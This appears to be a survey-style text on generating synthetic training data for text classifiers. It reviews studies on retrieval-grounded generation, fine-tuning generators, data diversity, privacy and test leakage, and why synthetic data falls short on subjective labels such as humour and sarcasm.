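Rewriting works even when the real texts are of another kind, such as product descriptions that the generator turns into reviews. Divekar and Durrett (2024), in *SynthesizRR*, built a method around this idea:

1. The developer collects a small labelled set, with 50 real examples per class, or 100 if there are only two classes.
2. A search model uses each example as a query and retrieves up to 50 related documents from a large collection. The program keeps those with a similarity to the query between 0.4 and 0.9. Documents below that range are probably irrelevant, and those above it may be copies of the query.
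3. The generator receives one document and an instruction to turn it into an item with the query's label. For political bias, it turns a news article into a slanted version. For humour, it turns a product description into a funny question about the product.

The prompt can also pair a few real examples with documents retrieved for them, which demonstrates how a document relates to a finished item. Every prompt contains a different document, so the generator doesn't have to recall thousands of products.

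Divekar and Durrett tested the method on six tasks with the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. A set of 8,000 product reviews written by people contained the names of 3,943 different organisations. Reviews generated with 32 examples in the prompt contained 480, and reviews generated from retrieved documents contained 2,718. The table gives the accuracy of a classifier trained on each kind of data.

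| Training data | Average of six tasks | Humour | Political bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt without examples | 65.3% | 74.4% | 72.6% |
| Retrieval without examples in the prompt | 77.3% | 82.5% | 69.8% |
| Prompt with 32 examples | 80.1% | 88.4% | 74.5% |
| Retrieval with three examples | 81.4% | 90.2% | 78.5% |
| The small labelled set alone | 80.3% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| Full real training set | 89.4% | 93.1% | 93.2% |

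Without examples in the prompt, retrieval added 12 points on average, although it had the advantage of using the labelled set as queries. With examples, the gain shrank to 1.3 points. The small labelled set alone did nearly as well on average as thousands of synthetic items, and better than any synthetic set on political bias. On humour, retrieval beat the small set by 5 points, so its benefit depends heavily on the task.

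Divekar and Durrett also compared their data with data Yu and colleagues had generated from assigned attributes. They trained classifiers on 6,000 items from each method to sort news articles into four classes. The classifiers were 84 to 86 per cent accurate when trained on the retrieval data generated with examples in the prompt, against 79.8 per cent for the attribute data. The retrieval method used real labelled examples and a huge collection of news, whereas the attribute method used no real articles. The generators also differed, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of retrieval alone.

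Retrieved documents can leave obvious traces in the generated text. One published synthetic review calls a microphone "right-angled" and praises its "flat-frequency response", both copied from the product description. The text gains real detail but loses some of a reviewer's style, since few customers use such phrases. Divekar and Durrett note that the method also needs a collection close to the task, which may not exist in many languages, and that its longer prompts cost more.

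The developer can also control which real texts the generator sees. In *Curating Grounded Synthetic Data with Global Perspectives for Equitable AI*, Törnquist and Caulk (2024) drew on news articles from 125 countries. They used a language model to translate and summarise the articles, grouped them by embedding similarity, and sampled from the groups while limiting how much any one country could contribute. This spreads the data across topics without anyone having to list them.

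This gave 5,049 summaries, of which 3,589 were used to train models that find names, dates and similar items in text. Average F1 on 18 standard tests rose by 2.5 to 3.3 points, though on one test it fell by 4 to 10 points. The study didn't include a comparison with a random sample of articles, so it can't show how much the grouping contributed. A single model summarised all the articles, which probably made the summaries more uniform in style than in topic.

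### Fine-tuning the generator on real data

Examples in a prompt affect one call, whereas fine-tuning changes the generator's probabilities for every call. Skobelev and colleagues found that fine-tuning on enough human answers brings a model's collision probability, the chance that two of its answers match, close to the human one. A model whose collision probability is lower than the human one is *over-dispersed*, meaning its answers vary more than people's.

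Fine-tuning on a small sample can push the ratio either way. Let $p_i$ be the share of people who give answer *i*, and let $b_i$ be the difference between that share and the probability that fine-tuned models give the answer on average. Let *V* be the variance of the models' probabilities across repeated runs with different samples, added up over the answers. The expected gap in collision probability is then

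$$\mathbb{E}[C_{\text{model}}] - C_{\text{people}} = V + \sum_i b_i^2 + 2\sum_i p_i b_i$$

The first two terms can't be negative, so they make the model more repetitive. The last can have either sign.

Suppose 70 per cent of reviewers call a film "good" and 30 per cent call it "great", so the human collision probability is 0.58. If every fine-tuned model learns a split of 60 to 40, *V* is zero, the second term is 0.02 and the third is −0.08. The models' collision probability is then 0.52, so they are over-dispersed. If half of the models learn 80 to 20 and the other half 40 to 60, the average split is the same but *V* is 0.08. The expected collision probability rises to 0.60, so the models are slightly too repetitive on average.

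Fine-tuning on a small sample can move a model further from the human level. Before fine-tuning, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model had a median ratio of 0.99 on a large American survey, almost exactly the human level. After fine-tuning on a small number of human answers, the ratio rose as high as 2.22, and it returned to about 1 only with more data. Beyond roughly 3,000 answers, all four models stayed within 10 per cent of the human level on all three surveys.

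In the programming experiment, only the two Qwen models started out over-dispersed. A developer who assumes that every generator is too repetitive could make such a model worse by asking for more variety.

A ratio of 1 does not mean that a model answers as people do. If 60 per cent of people answer yes and the model answers yes 40 per cent of the time, both have a collision probability of 0.52. Skobelev and colleagues therefore also measured *total variation distance*, the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match, which is 0.2 in this example.

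On the surveys, the median distance started at 0.32–0.76, depending on the model and the survey, and fine-tuning on all the data reduced it to 0.06–0.11. Measured against answers from people the researchers had left out of both training and model selection, it fell from 0.38–0.80 to 0.19–0.28. Part of that remaining distance is noise, because some of these groups had only about five answers per question, and five answers to a yes/no question can't split evenly.

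This is good evidence that fine-tuning can match a human distribution, but the answers were programs or choices from a short list, not free text with a label. The amount of data needed is also a practical obstacle. A developer with 3,000 labelled film reviews could train the classifier on them directly, and Nadăs and colleagues repeat an estimate in which 3,000 human labels gave better results than 6,000 generated sentences. Fine-tuning makes more sense for a developer who has many unlabelled texts, or who needs far more items than people have written.

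### Private texts and test sets

Grounding is impossible where no real texts exist, such as complaints about a product that is not yet on sale. Real texts may also contain private information, which the generator may copy. If one of 18 seed messages includes a customer's phone number, and each prompt contains three of the messages, the phone number will appear in about 930 of 5,600 prompts. A fine-tuned generator can also memorise such details and reproduce them much later.

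Rewriting can remove private details before the texts are used. On more than 20,000 test sentences covering 108 kinds of private information, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues found that Gemini 1.5 Pro removed 99 per cent of the private strings, while a commercial detection service detected 53 per cent. Gemini also made fewer false alarms, though it still altered some harmless numbers.

They then trained models on descriptions of fictional companies in which the name of the next chief executive was secret. The table gives the share of questions each model answered correctly.

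| Version of the training data | Public facts | Private facts |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32% | 26% |
| Redacted by the detection service | 0% | 0% |
| Rewritten by the language model | 25% | 0% |

The detection service removed every personal name, including public ones, while rewriting kept most of the useful content. But if rewriting missed 1 per cent of private strings, about 100 would remain in a dataset that had 10,000, so a developer with medical or financial records can't rely on rewriting alone.

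Real examples can also make a classifier look better than it is. If a seed text also appears in the test set, the generator may produce close variants of it, and the classifier will then be tested on a text similar to its training data. Retrieval carries the same risk, because a large web collection may contain the test items.

The simplest protection is to set the test data aside before generating anything. Wang, Kordi and colleagues wrote their 175 seed tasks without looking at the test set or existing datasets. Törnquist and Caulk used the latest articles as their test set and trained only on earlier ones. A developer can also delete generated items that closely resemble a test item. This catches lightly reworded copies, but it may miss a thorough rewrite that keeps the same unusual plot or joke.

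## When more variety makes a better trained model

Developers usually want varied training data so that the trained model makes fewer mistakes on real data, but a higher diversity score doesn't guarantee that. For example, verbalized sampling produced better mathematics models, but some prompts that a program had rewritten to increase variety produced worse classifiers of software requirements. Three studies have deliberately varied the diversity of synthetic data and measured the effect on models trained on it.

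### Topics, styles and generators in pretraining

Chen, Waheed and colleagues (2024), in *On the Diversity of Synthetic Data*, first built a diversity measure called *LLM Cluster-agent*. A language model proposes criteria for telling texts apart, such as subject or narrative structure, from samples of the dataset. It then sorts ten random texts into groups by those criteria and checks each group using a second prompt. The score is the number of groups divided by the number of texts per group, averaged over 5,000 rounds. Ten texts that form five pairs score 5/2, or 2.5, and ten that each form their own group score 10.

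GPT-4o wrote textbook-style passages on topics from a list of 620,000 taken from Wikipedia. Chen and colleagues mixed these passages with 34 billion tokens of real text, trained models with 350 million and 1.4 billion parameters from scratch, and then fine-tuned them on instruction examples. The table gives the larger model's average accuracy on eight tests of common sense and language understanding. Trained without synthetic text, it scored 54.76 per cent before fine-tuning and 57.16 after.

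| Topics | Texts per topic | Distinct texts | Passes through the synthetic data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10 | 1 million | 7.8 | 54.86% | 57.57% |
| 100,000 | 20 | 2 million | 4.5 | 55.02% | 58.19% |
| 100,000 | 30 | 3 million | 3.0 | 55.06% | 58.20% |
| 300,000 | 10 | 3 million | 2.6 | 55.30% | 58.03% |
| 300,000 | 20 | 6 million | 1.5 | 55.81% | 58.65% |
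| 300,000 | 30 | 9 million | 1.0 | 55.24% | 58.16% |

The number of passes differs because Chen and colleagues gave every dataset the same total weight in training, equivalent to 4.5 billion tokens, so the model saw the smaller ones several times. They conclude that more topics make a better model. But the two datasets with 3 million texts differ mainly in their number of topics, and tripling the topics there raised accuracy by 0.24 points before fine-tuning and lowered it by 0.17 after. Most of the advantage of the 300,000-topic datasets came with more distinct text and less repetition. Going from 20 to 30 texts on each of 300,000 topics lowered accuracy, so more text alone wasn't enough either. All these differences are below 1.1 points, and the results have no error margins.

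The test of prompt templates is more convincing because the datasets were closer in size, at 10 to 13 billion tokens. After fine-tuning, the larger model scored 59.88 per cent with a template that specified only the topic. It scored 60.97 when the template also varied the style (two kinds of textbook, blog post or wikiHow guide), and 61.32 when it added a persona as the intended reader. Asking GPT-4o to combine several topics in one text lowered the diversity score and reduced accuracy to 60.59. One of the eight tests, HellaSwag, takes many of its questions from wikiHow, so part of the gain from varying the style may come from training on text that resembles the test.

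Mixing text from four generators barely helped. The smaller model scored 51.72 per cent after training on the mixture and 51.61 per cent after training on GPT-4o's text alone. Text from the stronger generators was more varied and trained better models, but it was presumably also more accurate.

### Seven levels of variety in fine-tuning

In *What Matters in LLM-generated Data*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to write training data at seven levels of variety for two tasks. For questions about long stories, they lowered variety by replacing some of the generated questions with rewordings of others. For the task of supplying the last sentence of a five-sentence story, they drew the story topics from lists of 20 to 10,000. They then fine-tuned pretrained models with 124 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on each dataset and measured their loss on real test data. A lower loss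 is better.

On both tasks, loss generally fell as variety rose. Yet no generated dataset matched the real one, even though the most varied generated stories contained more distinct five-word sequences than the real ones. Zhu, Lin and colleagues attribute this gap to distribution shift. The divergence between generated and real data was at most 0.011 on the question task, but between 2.45 and 3.02 on the stories. The list of story topics included "Demon King", "Espionage" and "Time travel", whereas the real stories mostly describe everyday events.

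The shift may explain why every generated story dataset did worse than the real one. It can't explain the differences among the seven levels, because the most varied stories had the highest divergence, yet the loss still fell.

High variety hurt performance in some of the smaller experiments. When the researchers changed the number of questions per story, the 1-billion-parameter model improved with variety at first and then got worse, while the smallest model got worse throughout. They suggest that long stories are already hard for a small model, and that varied questions are even harder for it to fit.

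They also added generated question–answer pairs to about 2,200 real ones. This usually helped, and the less varied additions helped more, particularly for the 1-billion-parameter model. When they added generated stories to 2,000 real ones, the models gradually got worse. These results suggest adding moderately varied data when labels are scarce and the generated data stays close to the real distribution. The evidence against high variety comes from one task and from the smaller models.

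### Five prompts on six classification tasks

In *Data Generation Using Large Language Models for Text Classification*, Li, Bonatti and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo write 1,000 items for each of six tasks with each of five prompts. One prompt gave only the task, one added a random topic from a list of 500, and the other three included one, three and five real examples respectively. They trained the classifier RoBERTa on the items alone or together with 100 real ones. The table gives F1 averaged over the five prompts.

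| Task | Synthetic items only | With 100 real items |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.845 | 0.874 |
| Yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ) | 0.641 | 0.742 |
| News headlines | 0.604 | 0.742 |
| Star ratings of Amazon reviews | 0.475 | 0.527 |
| Whether one text follows from another (RTE) | 0.574 | 0.653 |
| Emotions in tweets | 0.404 | 0.568 |

The prompt with random topics usually produced the most varied data, and the plain prompt the least. Without real items, the plain prompt gave the worst classifier on four of the six tasks, and random topics gave the best or nearly the best on four. Adding 100 real items made the variety of the synthetic data matter less, perhaps because the real items supplied some of the missing cases. Synthetic data improved results by 3 to 26 per cent when the developer had 100 real items, but with 1,000 it helped on only four tasks, by less than 5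 per cent.

BoolQ shows how a varied dataset can fail. When the prompt specified that the answer had to be "false", the generator often wrote questions with words such as "only" or "significant" that revealed the answer. One question asks whether the Mars Exploration Rover mission involved only one rover. A classifier can learn to rely on such words instead of the passage. Li and colleagues then had the generator, without seeing the answer, reword the questions as people would type them into a search engine.

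| Prompt | Questions with hint words | F1 | Hint words after rewording | F1 after rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random topic | 230 | 0.19 | 208 | 0.77 |
| One example | 131 | 0.38 | 74 | 0.74 |
| Three examples | 90 | 0.55 | 30 | 0.51 |
| Five examples | 57 | 0.53 | 28 | 0.48 |
| Plain | 11 | 0.71 | not reworded | not reworded |

Before rewording, the random-topic data was the worst of the five, and the repetitive plain data was the best. Li and colleagues attribute this to the hint words, but their table only partly supports this. Rewording removed 22 of the 230 hints from the random-topic data, yet F1 rose from 0.19 to 0.77. With three examples, it removed two thirds of the hints, and F1 fell slightly. Real BoolQ questions come from web searches, so rewording may have helped mainly by making the questions more realistic. Adding 100 real items to the original random-topic data raised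 F1 almost as much, to 0.75.

### Why a correlation proves little

Li and colleagues also compared each dataset's average similarity with the classifier's F1. Datasets with less similar items tended to have a higher F1 on three tasks, but the link was weak on the other three. Each comparison has only five points, one per prompt, so even a correlation of 0.85 could arise by chance.

The deeper problem is that the prompts change several things at once, which more data points would not fix. Suppose a developer makes three sets of film reviews, asking for more detail each time. The sets cover 5, 10 and 20 topics, their reviews average 20, 40 and 80 words, and a classifier trained on them reaches 70, 75 and 80 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rises with both diversity and length, and no calculation on these three results can separate the two effects.

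Label errors can also hide the benefit of diversity. If the extra topics raise the trained model's accuracy by six points and the wrong labels that come with them lower it by six, diversity and accuracy will appear unrelated. This is a realistic worry, since label accuracy had about twice the weight of diversity in Chung and colleagues' regression.

The evidence that DCScore tracks performance has the same weakness. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues had Llama 2 write film reviews at three temperatures, with and without examples in the prompt, and trained RoBERTa to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

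| Temperature | DCScore, no examples | Accuracy, no examples | DCScore, with examples | Accuracy, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 482 | 89.10% | 1,376 | 70.07% |
| 0.7 | 1,745 | 89.70% | 1,958 | 73.19% |
| 1.2 | 2,082 | 90.37% | 2,048 | 73.41% |

Accuracy rises with DCScore in both cases, but ranking the datasets by temperature alone would give the same order. Without examples, DCScore more than quadrupled while accuracy rose by only 1.3 points. With examples, the most varied dataset did better than the middle one only after the researchers trained on it for two to three times as long. The test reviews were also generated, at all three temperatures. A classifier trained only on the narrow low-temperature reviews was therefore tested partly on unfamiliar text, which favours the varied datasets. These results do not show that a higher DCScore improves results on real reviews.

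Diversity still predicts performance only moderately when many more datasets are compared. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) compares 112 ways of generating examples for classifiers that detect unwanted behaviour such as sycophancy. Classifiers tended to be worse when a larger share of the generated texts actually showed the behaviour. Adding a diversity term to a score based on this success rate and coherence made the score's correlation with performance positive on every dataset. But the correlation never exceeded 0.49, so the combined score accounts for at most a quarter of the variation in performance.

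### What a controlled test would hold fixed

A controlled test would draw every training set from one large pool of film reviews written by a single generator. Every set would have the same number of reviews, the same mix of lengths and the same class balance. The same person or model would check all the labels, so that each set had the same share of errors. The sets would then differ only in how many topics they covered.

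Varied data can take longer to learn, so the developer would stop each run when accuracy on the same set of real reviews stopped improving, rather than after a fixed number of training passes. The developer would need several random draws from the pool at each level of variety, and would run the final test on real reviews from both a familiar and an unfamiliar source.

*Prismatic Synthesis* (2025) comes close to this design. It compared many training sets of equal size, all drawn from one large synthetic pool to control for quality. It measured diversity with *G-Vendi*, which applies the Vendi score to gradients instead of embeddings. An item's gradient describes how training on it would change a model's weights. The paper trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics and a smaller classifier on RTE-style questions, and tested each on seven unfamiliar benchmarks. Performance rose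 strongly with the logarithm of G-Vendi, so each doubling of G-Vendi brought a similar gain. This is the best evidence that variety itself can help, though it covers only unfamiliar tests.

Havrilla and colleagues conclude from a literature survey that diversity in training data mostly improves results on unfamiliar data, while quality mostly improves results on familiar data. In one study they describe, Bukharin and Zhao selected a fixed number of instruction examples and varied the balance between quality and diversity. Models trained on the more diverse but lower-quality selections did worse on average but better on the hardest instructions.

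### How a classifier learns synthetic items

*Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) also studies datasets, by recording the probability that a classifier gives to each item's correct label at successive points in training. An item's *confidence* is the average of those probabilities, its *variability* is their standard deviation, and its *correctness* is the share of times the classifier chose the correct label. A review with probabilities of 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 and 1.00 is easy, with a confidence of 0.95 and a variability of 0.04. One with 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.9 is ambiguous, with a confidence of 0.58 and a variability of 0.29. In earlier work on human data, ambiguous items tended to lie near the boundary between classes, where training on them can help a classifier most.

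Several open models wrote film reviews labelled on a five-point sentiment scale and tweets labelled with emotions. Most of the generated datasets were easier to learn than the human ones. The 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 produced no hard examples for the emotion task. Four kinds of prompt, including one that asked for ambiguous items, had no consistent effect on how easy the data was.

The table gives accuracy on real film reviews after training on each whole dataset, or on only the third of its items with the highest confidence or correctness.

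| Source of the reviews | All items | Highest confidence | Highest correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.7% | 17.6% | 39.0% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 43.0% | 38.6% | 38.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 40.4% | 28.9% | 35.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 38.3% | 19.9% | 42.4% |
| People | 58.1% | 56.5% | 59.3% |

Lago and colleagues removed near-copies and matched the size of each synthetic dataset to the human one, but classifiers trained on the synthetic datasets still scored 15 to 20 points lower. The easiest human reviews were nearly enough to train the classifier, but training on the easiest Llama reviews produced one no better than a classifier that labels every review neutral. Single runs varied a lot, though. Training on a random third of Olmo's reviews also gave a score of 17.6 per cent, while training on the high-confidence third gave 38.6.

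### Coverage and correct labels

A result from the theory of *domain adaptation*, which concerns models that train on one kind of data and work on another, helps explain when variety pays. *SynQuE* (2025) uses it to justify measuring how close a synthetic dataset is to real data. In simplified form, the usual version of the bound is

$$\text{error on real data} \;\le\; \text{error on synthetic data} + D + \lambda$$

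Here *D* measures how far the synthetic texts are from the real ones, and λ is the lowest combined error that any single classifier could achieve on both. If the synthetic labels follow a different rule from the real ones, no single classifier can predict both accurately, so λ is large.

Adding reviews about sound editing reduces *D* if real reviewers discuss it and the dataset had no such reviews. Adding stories about demon kings increases *D* if the test stories are about everyday life. A sarcastic review with the wrong label may bring the texts closer to real ones but increase λ. The bound is only an upper limit on the error, so it can't predict the size of a gain, but it fits the experiments. Added variety helps when it covers cases the trained model will be used on and the labels remain correct.

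## Why synthetic data falls short on subjective labels

Covering real cases and keeping the labels correct are both harder when the label depends on the reader. Most people can tell from the words alone that an article is about sport, but whether a headline is sarcastic is partly a matter of interpretation. A task's *subjectivity* is how much its labels depend on the reader. *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) tested whether subjectivity explains why synthetic data works well on some tasks and badly on others.

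### Ten tasks, ranked

Four of the ten tasks covered news topics, relations between two names in a Wikipedia sentence, sentiment in IMDB film reviews, and spam in text messages. The other six covered emotions in Reddit comments, emotions in tweets, irony in tweets, sarcasm in headlines, sentiment in financial news, and humour in short texts.

To rank the tasks, the researchers recruited workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs, and kept the answers of the 54 who passed an attention check. Each worker saw ten random pairs of tasks, with descriptions and examples, and chose the more objective task in each pair. This gave 540 judgements, or about 12 for each of the 45 possible pairs. A task counted as objective if people could label its texts from clear features such as keywords, without personal biases or emotions affecting the answer.

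An algorithm then sorted the tasks by the majority judgement on each pair. If workers judged task A more subjective than B, B more subjective than C, and C more subjective than A, all three got the same level. News topics ranked least subjective, followed by relations, then film reviews and spam. The other six tasks formed the most subjective group.

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote 3,000 texts per label in each of two conditions. In the zero-shot condition, one prompt gave the model a context, such as a role as a film critic, and a second asked for a text with a given label and length. The program also sent this follow-up prompt: "Can you provide something more diverse compared to the previously generated data?" It sent the prompt after every ten texts if they had at most 30 words, and after every text if they were longer.

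In the few-shot condition, each request also contained a few real labelled texts and an instruction not to simply rewrite them. The program drew these examples at random from a tenth of the real training set. The paper describes the follow-up line only for the zero-shot condition.

Li, Zhu and colleagues trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers on each kind of data, using equal amounts of real and synthetic text, and tested them on real texts. The table gives BERT's macro-F1 averaged over three runs, with the difference from the score after training on real data in brackets.

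| Task | Real data | Zero-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 95.3 | 89.3 (−6.0) | 91.5 (−3.8) |
| Relations | 98.6 | 92.4 (−6.2) | 96.4 (−2.2) |
| Film reviews | 87.6 | 81.2 (−6.4) | 81.1 (−6.5) |
| Spam | 97.2 | 93.8 (−3.4) | 94.3 (−2.9) |
| Reddit emotions | 93.7 | 72.7 (−21.0) | 81.9 (−11.8) |
| Tweet emotions | 77.7 | 58.1 (−19.6) | 64.6 (−13.1) |
| Irony | 72.2 | 63.4 (−8.8) | 81.5 (+9.3) |
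| Sarcasm | 89.9 | 51.1 (−38.8) | 63.6 (−26.3) |
| Financial sentiment | 83.2 | 48.2 (−35.0) | 70.6 (−12.6) |
| Humour | 97.0 | 56.0 (−41.0) | 86.9 (−10.1) |

Zero-shot data lowered the classifier's score by an average of 5.5 points on the four less subjective tasks and 27.4 points on the other six. With few-shot data, the average drops were about 4 and 11 points. Humour and sarcasm each have two classes of roughly equal size, so random guessing would score about 50, and the zero-shot classifiers for these tasks did little better on real texts.

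RoBERTa's results follow the same pattern, although the paper misprints one difference. On film reviews, RoBERTa scored 89.0 with real data and 82.4 with few-shot data, a loss of 6.6 points, which the paper prints as 1.6. Correcting the error raises RoBERTa's average loss over the ten tasks from 6.7 points to just over 7.

Zero-shot data also did well on four other tasks that the researchers considered less subjective, with losses of 2.4 to 6.5 points on BBC news, Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and SST-2 film review sentences.

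A stronger generator made little difference on the subjective tasks. On humour, BERT scored 51.5 when trained on data from GPT-2 Large, a 2019 model with 774 million parameters, compared with 57.2 for data from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and 56.0 for data from GPT-3.5-Turbo. On irony, the three scores were 60.8, 63.1 and 63.4. The clearest benefit from GPT-3.5-Turbo was on spam, where its data gave a score of 93.8, against 86.4 for GPT-2 Large.

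The researchers first examined lack of variety as an explanation. They measured variety with remote-clique and the Chamfer distance. Real data was generally the most varied, followed by few-shot data and then zero-shot data. The drop in Chamfer distance from real to zero-shot data was significantly larger for the six subjective tasks than for the other four (p < 0.01).

This fits the idea that the generator kept returning near-copies of a few typical jokes or sad tweets. But the test compared a group of only six tasks with a group of four, the groups differ in more than subjectivity, and no experiment changed the variety of the examples alone.

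### Agreement on individual texts

Subjectivity also varies within a task, because some jokes are more obvious than others. To measure it, Li, Zhu and colleagues took 50 test texts from each class and had at least three workers label each one. The agreement on text *i* is the share of its workers who chose the most common label:

$$a_i = \frac{\max_{y} \sum_{k=1}^{K_i} \mathbb{1}(r_{ik} = y)}{K_i}$$

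Here $K_i$ is the number of workers who labelled the text, $r_{ik}$ is the label that worker *k* chose, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when that label is *y* and 0 otherwise. If five of eight workers call a headline sarcastic, its agreement is 5/8, or about 0.63.

The researchers also report Krippendorff's α, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{expected}}}$$

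The first *D* is the observed disagreement, and the second is the disagreement expected if the labels had nothing to do with the texts. An α of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

| Task | Average agreement | α | Loss with zero-shot data |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.80 | 0.51 | 6.0 |
| Relations | 0.78 | 0.43 | 6.2 |
| Reddit emotions | 0.69 | 0.30 | 21.0 |
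| Spam | 0.73 | 0.27 | 3.4 |
| Film reviews | 0.76 | 0.19 | 6.4 |
| Tweet emotions | 0.64 | 0.17 | 19.6 |
| Humour | 0.68 | 0.06 | 41.0 |
| Irony | 0.68 | 0.03 | 8.8 |
| Sarcasm | 0.64 | 0.01 | 38.8 |
| Financial sentiment | 0.57 | −0.03 | 35.0 |

The average agreement overstates how consistent the workers were. If eight people tossed coins to choose between two labels, the more common label would get 64 per cent of the votes on average. The sarcasm headlines were labelled by an average of 7.7 workers each, and their agreement was also 64 per cent.

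Some of the disagreement is probably due to carelessness. The IMDB dataset contains only clearly favourable or unfavourable reviews, so people should rarely disagree about them, yet α was 0.19. If the workers were careless, the scores for humour and irony would understate how well attentive readers agree.

Next, the researchers measured the zero-shot BERT classifier's accuracy on texts above a minimum level of agreement, and repeated this as they raised the minimum. Accuracy rose with agreement on eight of the ten tasks, often with a rank correlation above 0.85. Classifiers trained on real data generally showed the same trend more weakly. Ambiguous texts therefore seem harder for any classifier, and more so for one trained on synthetic data.

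The high correlations are weaker evidence than they seem. Every text with agreement above 0.8 is also in the set above 0.7, so neighbouring points on the curve share most of their texts and aren't independent. The two-class tasks also had only 100 texts each, and few of those texts remain at the highest levels of agreement.

Sarcasm and financial sentiment were the exceptions. Li, Zhu and colleagues suggest that the classifiers did poorly on every kind of text in these tasks because GPT-3.5-Turbo lacked the necessary knowledge of politics and finance. A simpler possible explanation is that the tasks had the two lowest values of α, so their agreement scores contained little information about which texts were ambiguous. This may not be the full explanation, because irony showed the trend with an α of only 0.03.

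### What the prompts and examples contributed

The zero-shot condition always included the follow-up line, so the line's effect on the variety and accuracy of the jokes is unknown. In this study, a general request for variety, repeated hundreds of times, did not produce a usable humour or sarcasm dataset. The main prompts for most tasks also told the model to be creative and write unique texts. No condition omitted that instruction, so its effect is also unknown.

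The prompts also differed between tasks in ways that could affect variety. Film review prompts specified a genre, a simple version of assigning attributes. Humour prompts gave a general description of devices such as parody and double meaning, then specified only the label and the length. The better film review prompt could therefore explain part of the difference between film reviews and humour.

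Few-shot synthetic data improved most scores, but generating it required real labelled texts, sometimes many. The humour examples came from a pool of 16,000 texts, which was a tenth of the training set and more than the 6,000 texts the generator wrote. The irony pool held only about 286 tweets. The researchers also trained BERT directly on each pool, which a developer with those labelled texts could do without a generator.

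| Task | Real pool alone | Few-shot synthetic data | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humour | 94.8 | 86.9 | 93.3 |
| Sarcasm | 76.1 | 63.6 | 77.5 |
| Reddit emotions | 92.5 | 81.9 | 91.8 |
| Tweet emotions | 64.5 | 64.6 | 70.4 |
| Irony | 67.3 | 81.5 | 81.2 |
| Financial sentiment | 72.5 | 70.6 | 74.6 |

Training on the pool of real texts alone gave a better classifier than training on the synthetic data on seven of the ten tasks. Adding synthetic data to the pool helped on five of them, including four of the six subjective tasks. The gain was large for irony and tweet emotions, where the pools were small, and at most about two points for sarcasm and financial sentiment. So a developer with a small set of labelled emotional tweets has reason to try adding synthetic ones, but replacing real texts with synthetic ones usually gives a worse classifier.

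Real examples may have helped by showing the generator what real texts look like, as well as by adding variety. Few-shot texts were significantly closer to the real examples than zero-shot texts on every task except film reviews, which was also the only task where few-shot examples did not raise BERT's score.

### When the label follows the source

Subjectivity alone doesn't easily explain why synthetic data falls short on sarcasm. Workers agreed about sarcastic headlines no more than chance, yet a BERT classifier trained on real headlines scored 89.9. If the labels depended on the reader's interpretation, a classifier shouldn't be able to predict them so well.

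*News Headlines Dataset For Sarcasm Detection* (Misra, 2022) bases each headline's label on its source, not on readers' judgments. Every headline from The Onion, a satirical newspaper, has the label "sarcastic", and every headline from the news site HuffPost has the label "not sarcastic". Misra chose this method to avoid the noisy labels of earlier Twitter datasets, reasoning that The Onion exists to publish sarcastic news.

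A classifier trained on thousands of headlines from HuffPost and The Onion can learn how each site writes, but a reader who sees one headline without its source has to decide whether it is a joke. In a small test in *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (2025), ChatGPT correctly classified 43 of 50 headlines from HuffPost but only 28 of 50 from The Onion. Its overall accuracy of 71 per cent was far below that of classifiers trained on the dataset.

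The humour dataset has the same problem. *ColBERT* (Annamoradnejad and Zoghi, 2020) combined 100,000 jokes from Reddit with 100,000 HuffPost headlines. To try to remove the obvious differences, the researchers kept only texts of 10 to 18 words and changed the capitalization of the headlines. Even so, a classifier that only counts words was 87.6 per cent accurate, and their own model, also called ColBERT, reached 98.2 per cent. Jokes and headlines use different words, so a classifier can separate them without recognising humour.

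*You Told Me That Joke Twice* (Baranov, Kniazhevsky and Braslavski, 2023) tested ColBERT on other material. The model classified as humorous 95 per cent of dialogue from the horror series *The Walking Dead* and 92 per cent of dialogue from Dickens's *The Old Curiosity Shop*, but only 11 per cent of The Onion's headlines. This is what one would expect if the model had learned to recognise headlines and labelled most other text as humorous.

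Other humour classifiers also rely on surface features. *What do Humor Classifiers Learn?* (Lima Inácio et al., 2023) found that the best ones depended mostly on stylistic cues such as punctuation and question words. In *One Joke to Rule them All?* (Turgeman, Shani and Shahaf, 2025), a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model trained on the Onion and HuffPost headlines was 97 per cent accurate on other headlines from the same dataset, but only 56 to 65 per cent accurate on Reddit jokes, one-liners and funny questions about Amazon products.

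The low zero-shot score on the humour task may partly reflect the prompt, which asked for a humorous or non-humorous short text without mentioning Reddit or headlines. The generator had no reason to write its serious texts as HuffPost headlines, so the classifier may never have seen a headline before the test. The real training data, like the test data, came from Reddit and HuffPost headlines. With few-shot examples from both sources in the prompt, the score rose from 56.0 to 86.9.

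A classifier trained on real humour from another source does little better than one trained on zero-shot data. When Turgeman and colleagues trained Mistral on one type of humour and tested it on another, across four datasets, its accuracy was between 51 and 75 per cent. The zero-shot BERT classifier in Li, Zhu and colleagues' study was 61.7 per cent accurate on humour, which is within that range, although the models and test sets differ. On sarcasm it was only 51.2 per cent accurate, whereas Mistral reached 67 to 75 per cent on the same headlines after training on other kinds of humour. In *Generalizable Sarcasm Detection Is Just Around The Corner, Of Course!*, Jang and Frassinelli (2024) found that most models trained on one sarcasm dataset also failed to generalise to others.

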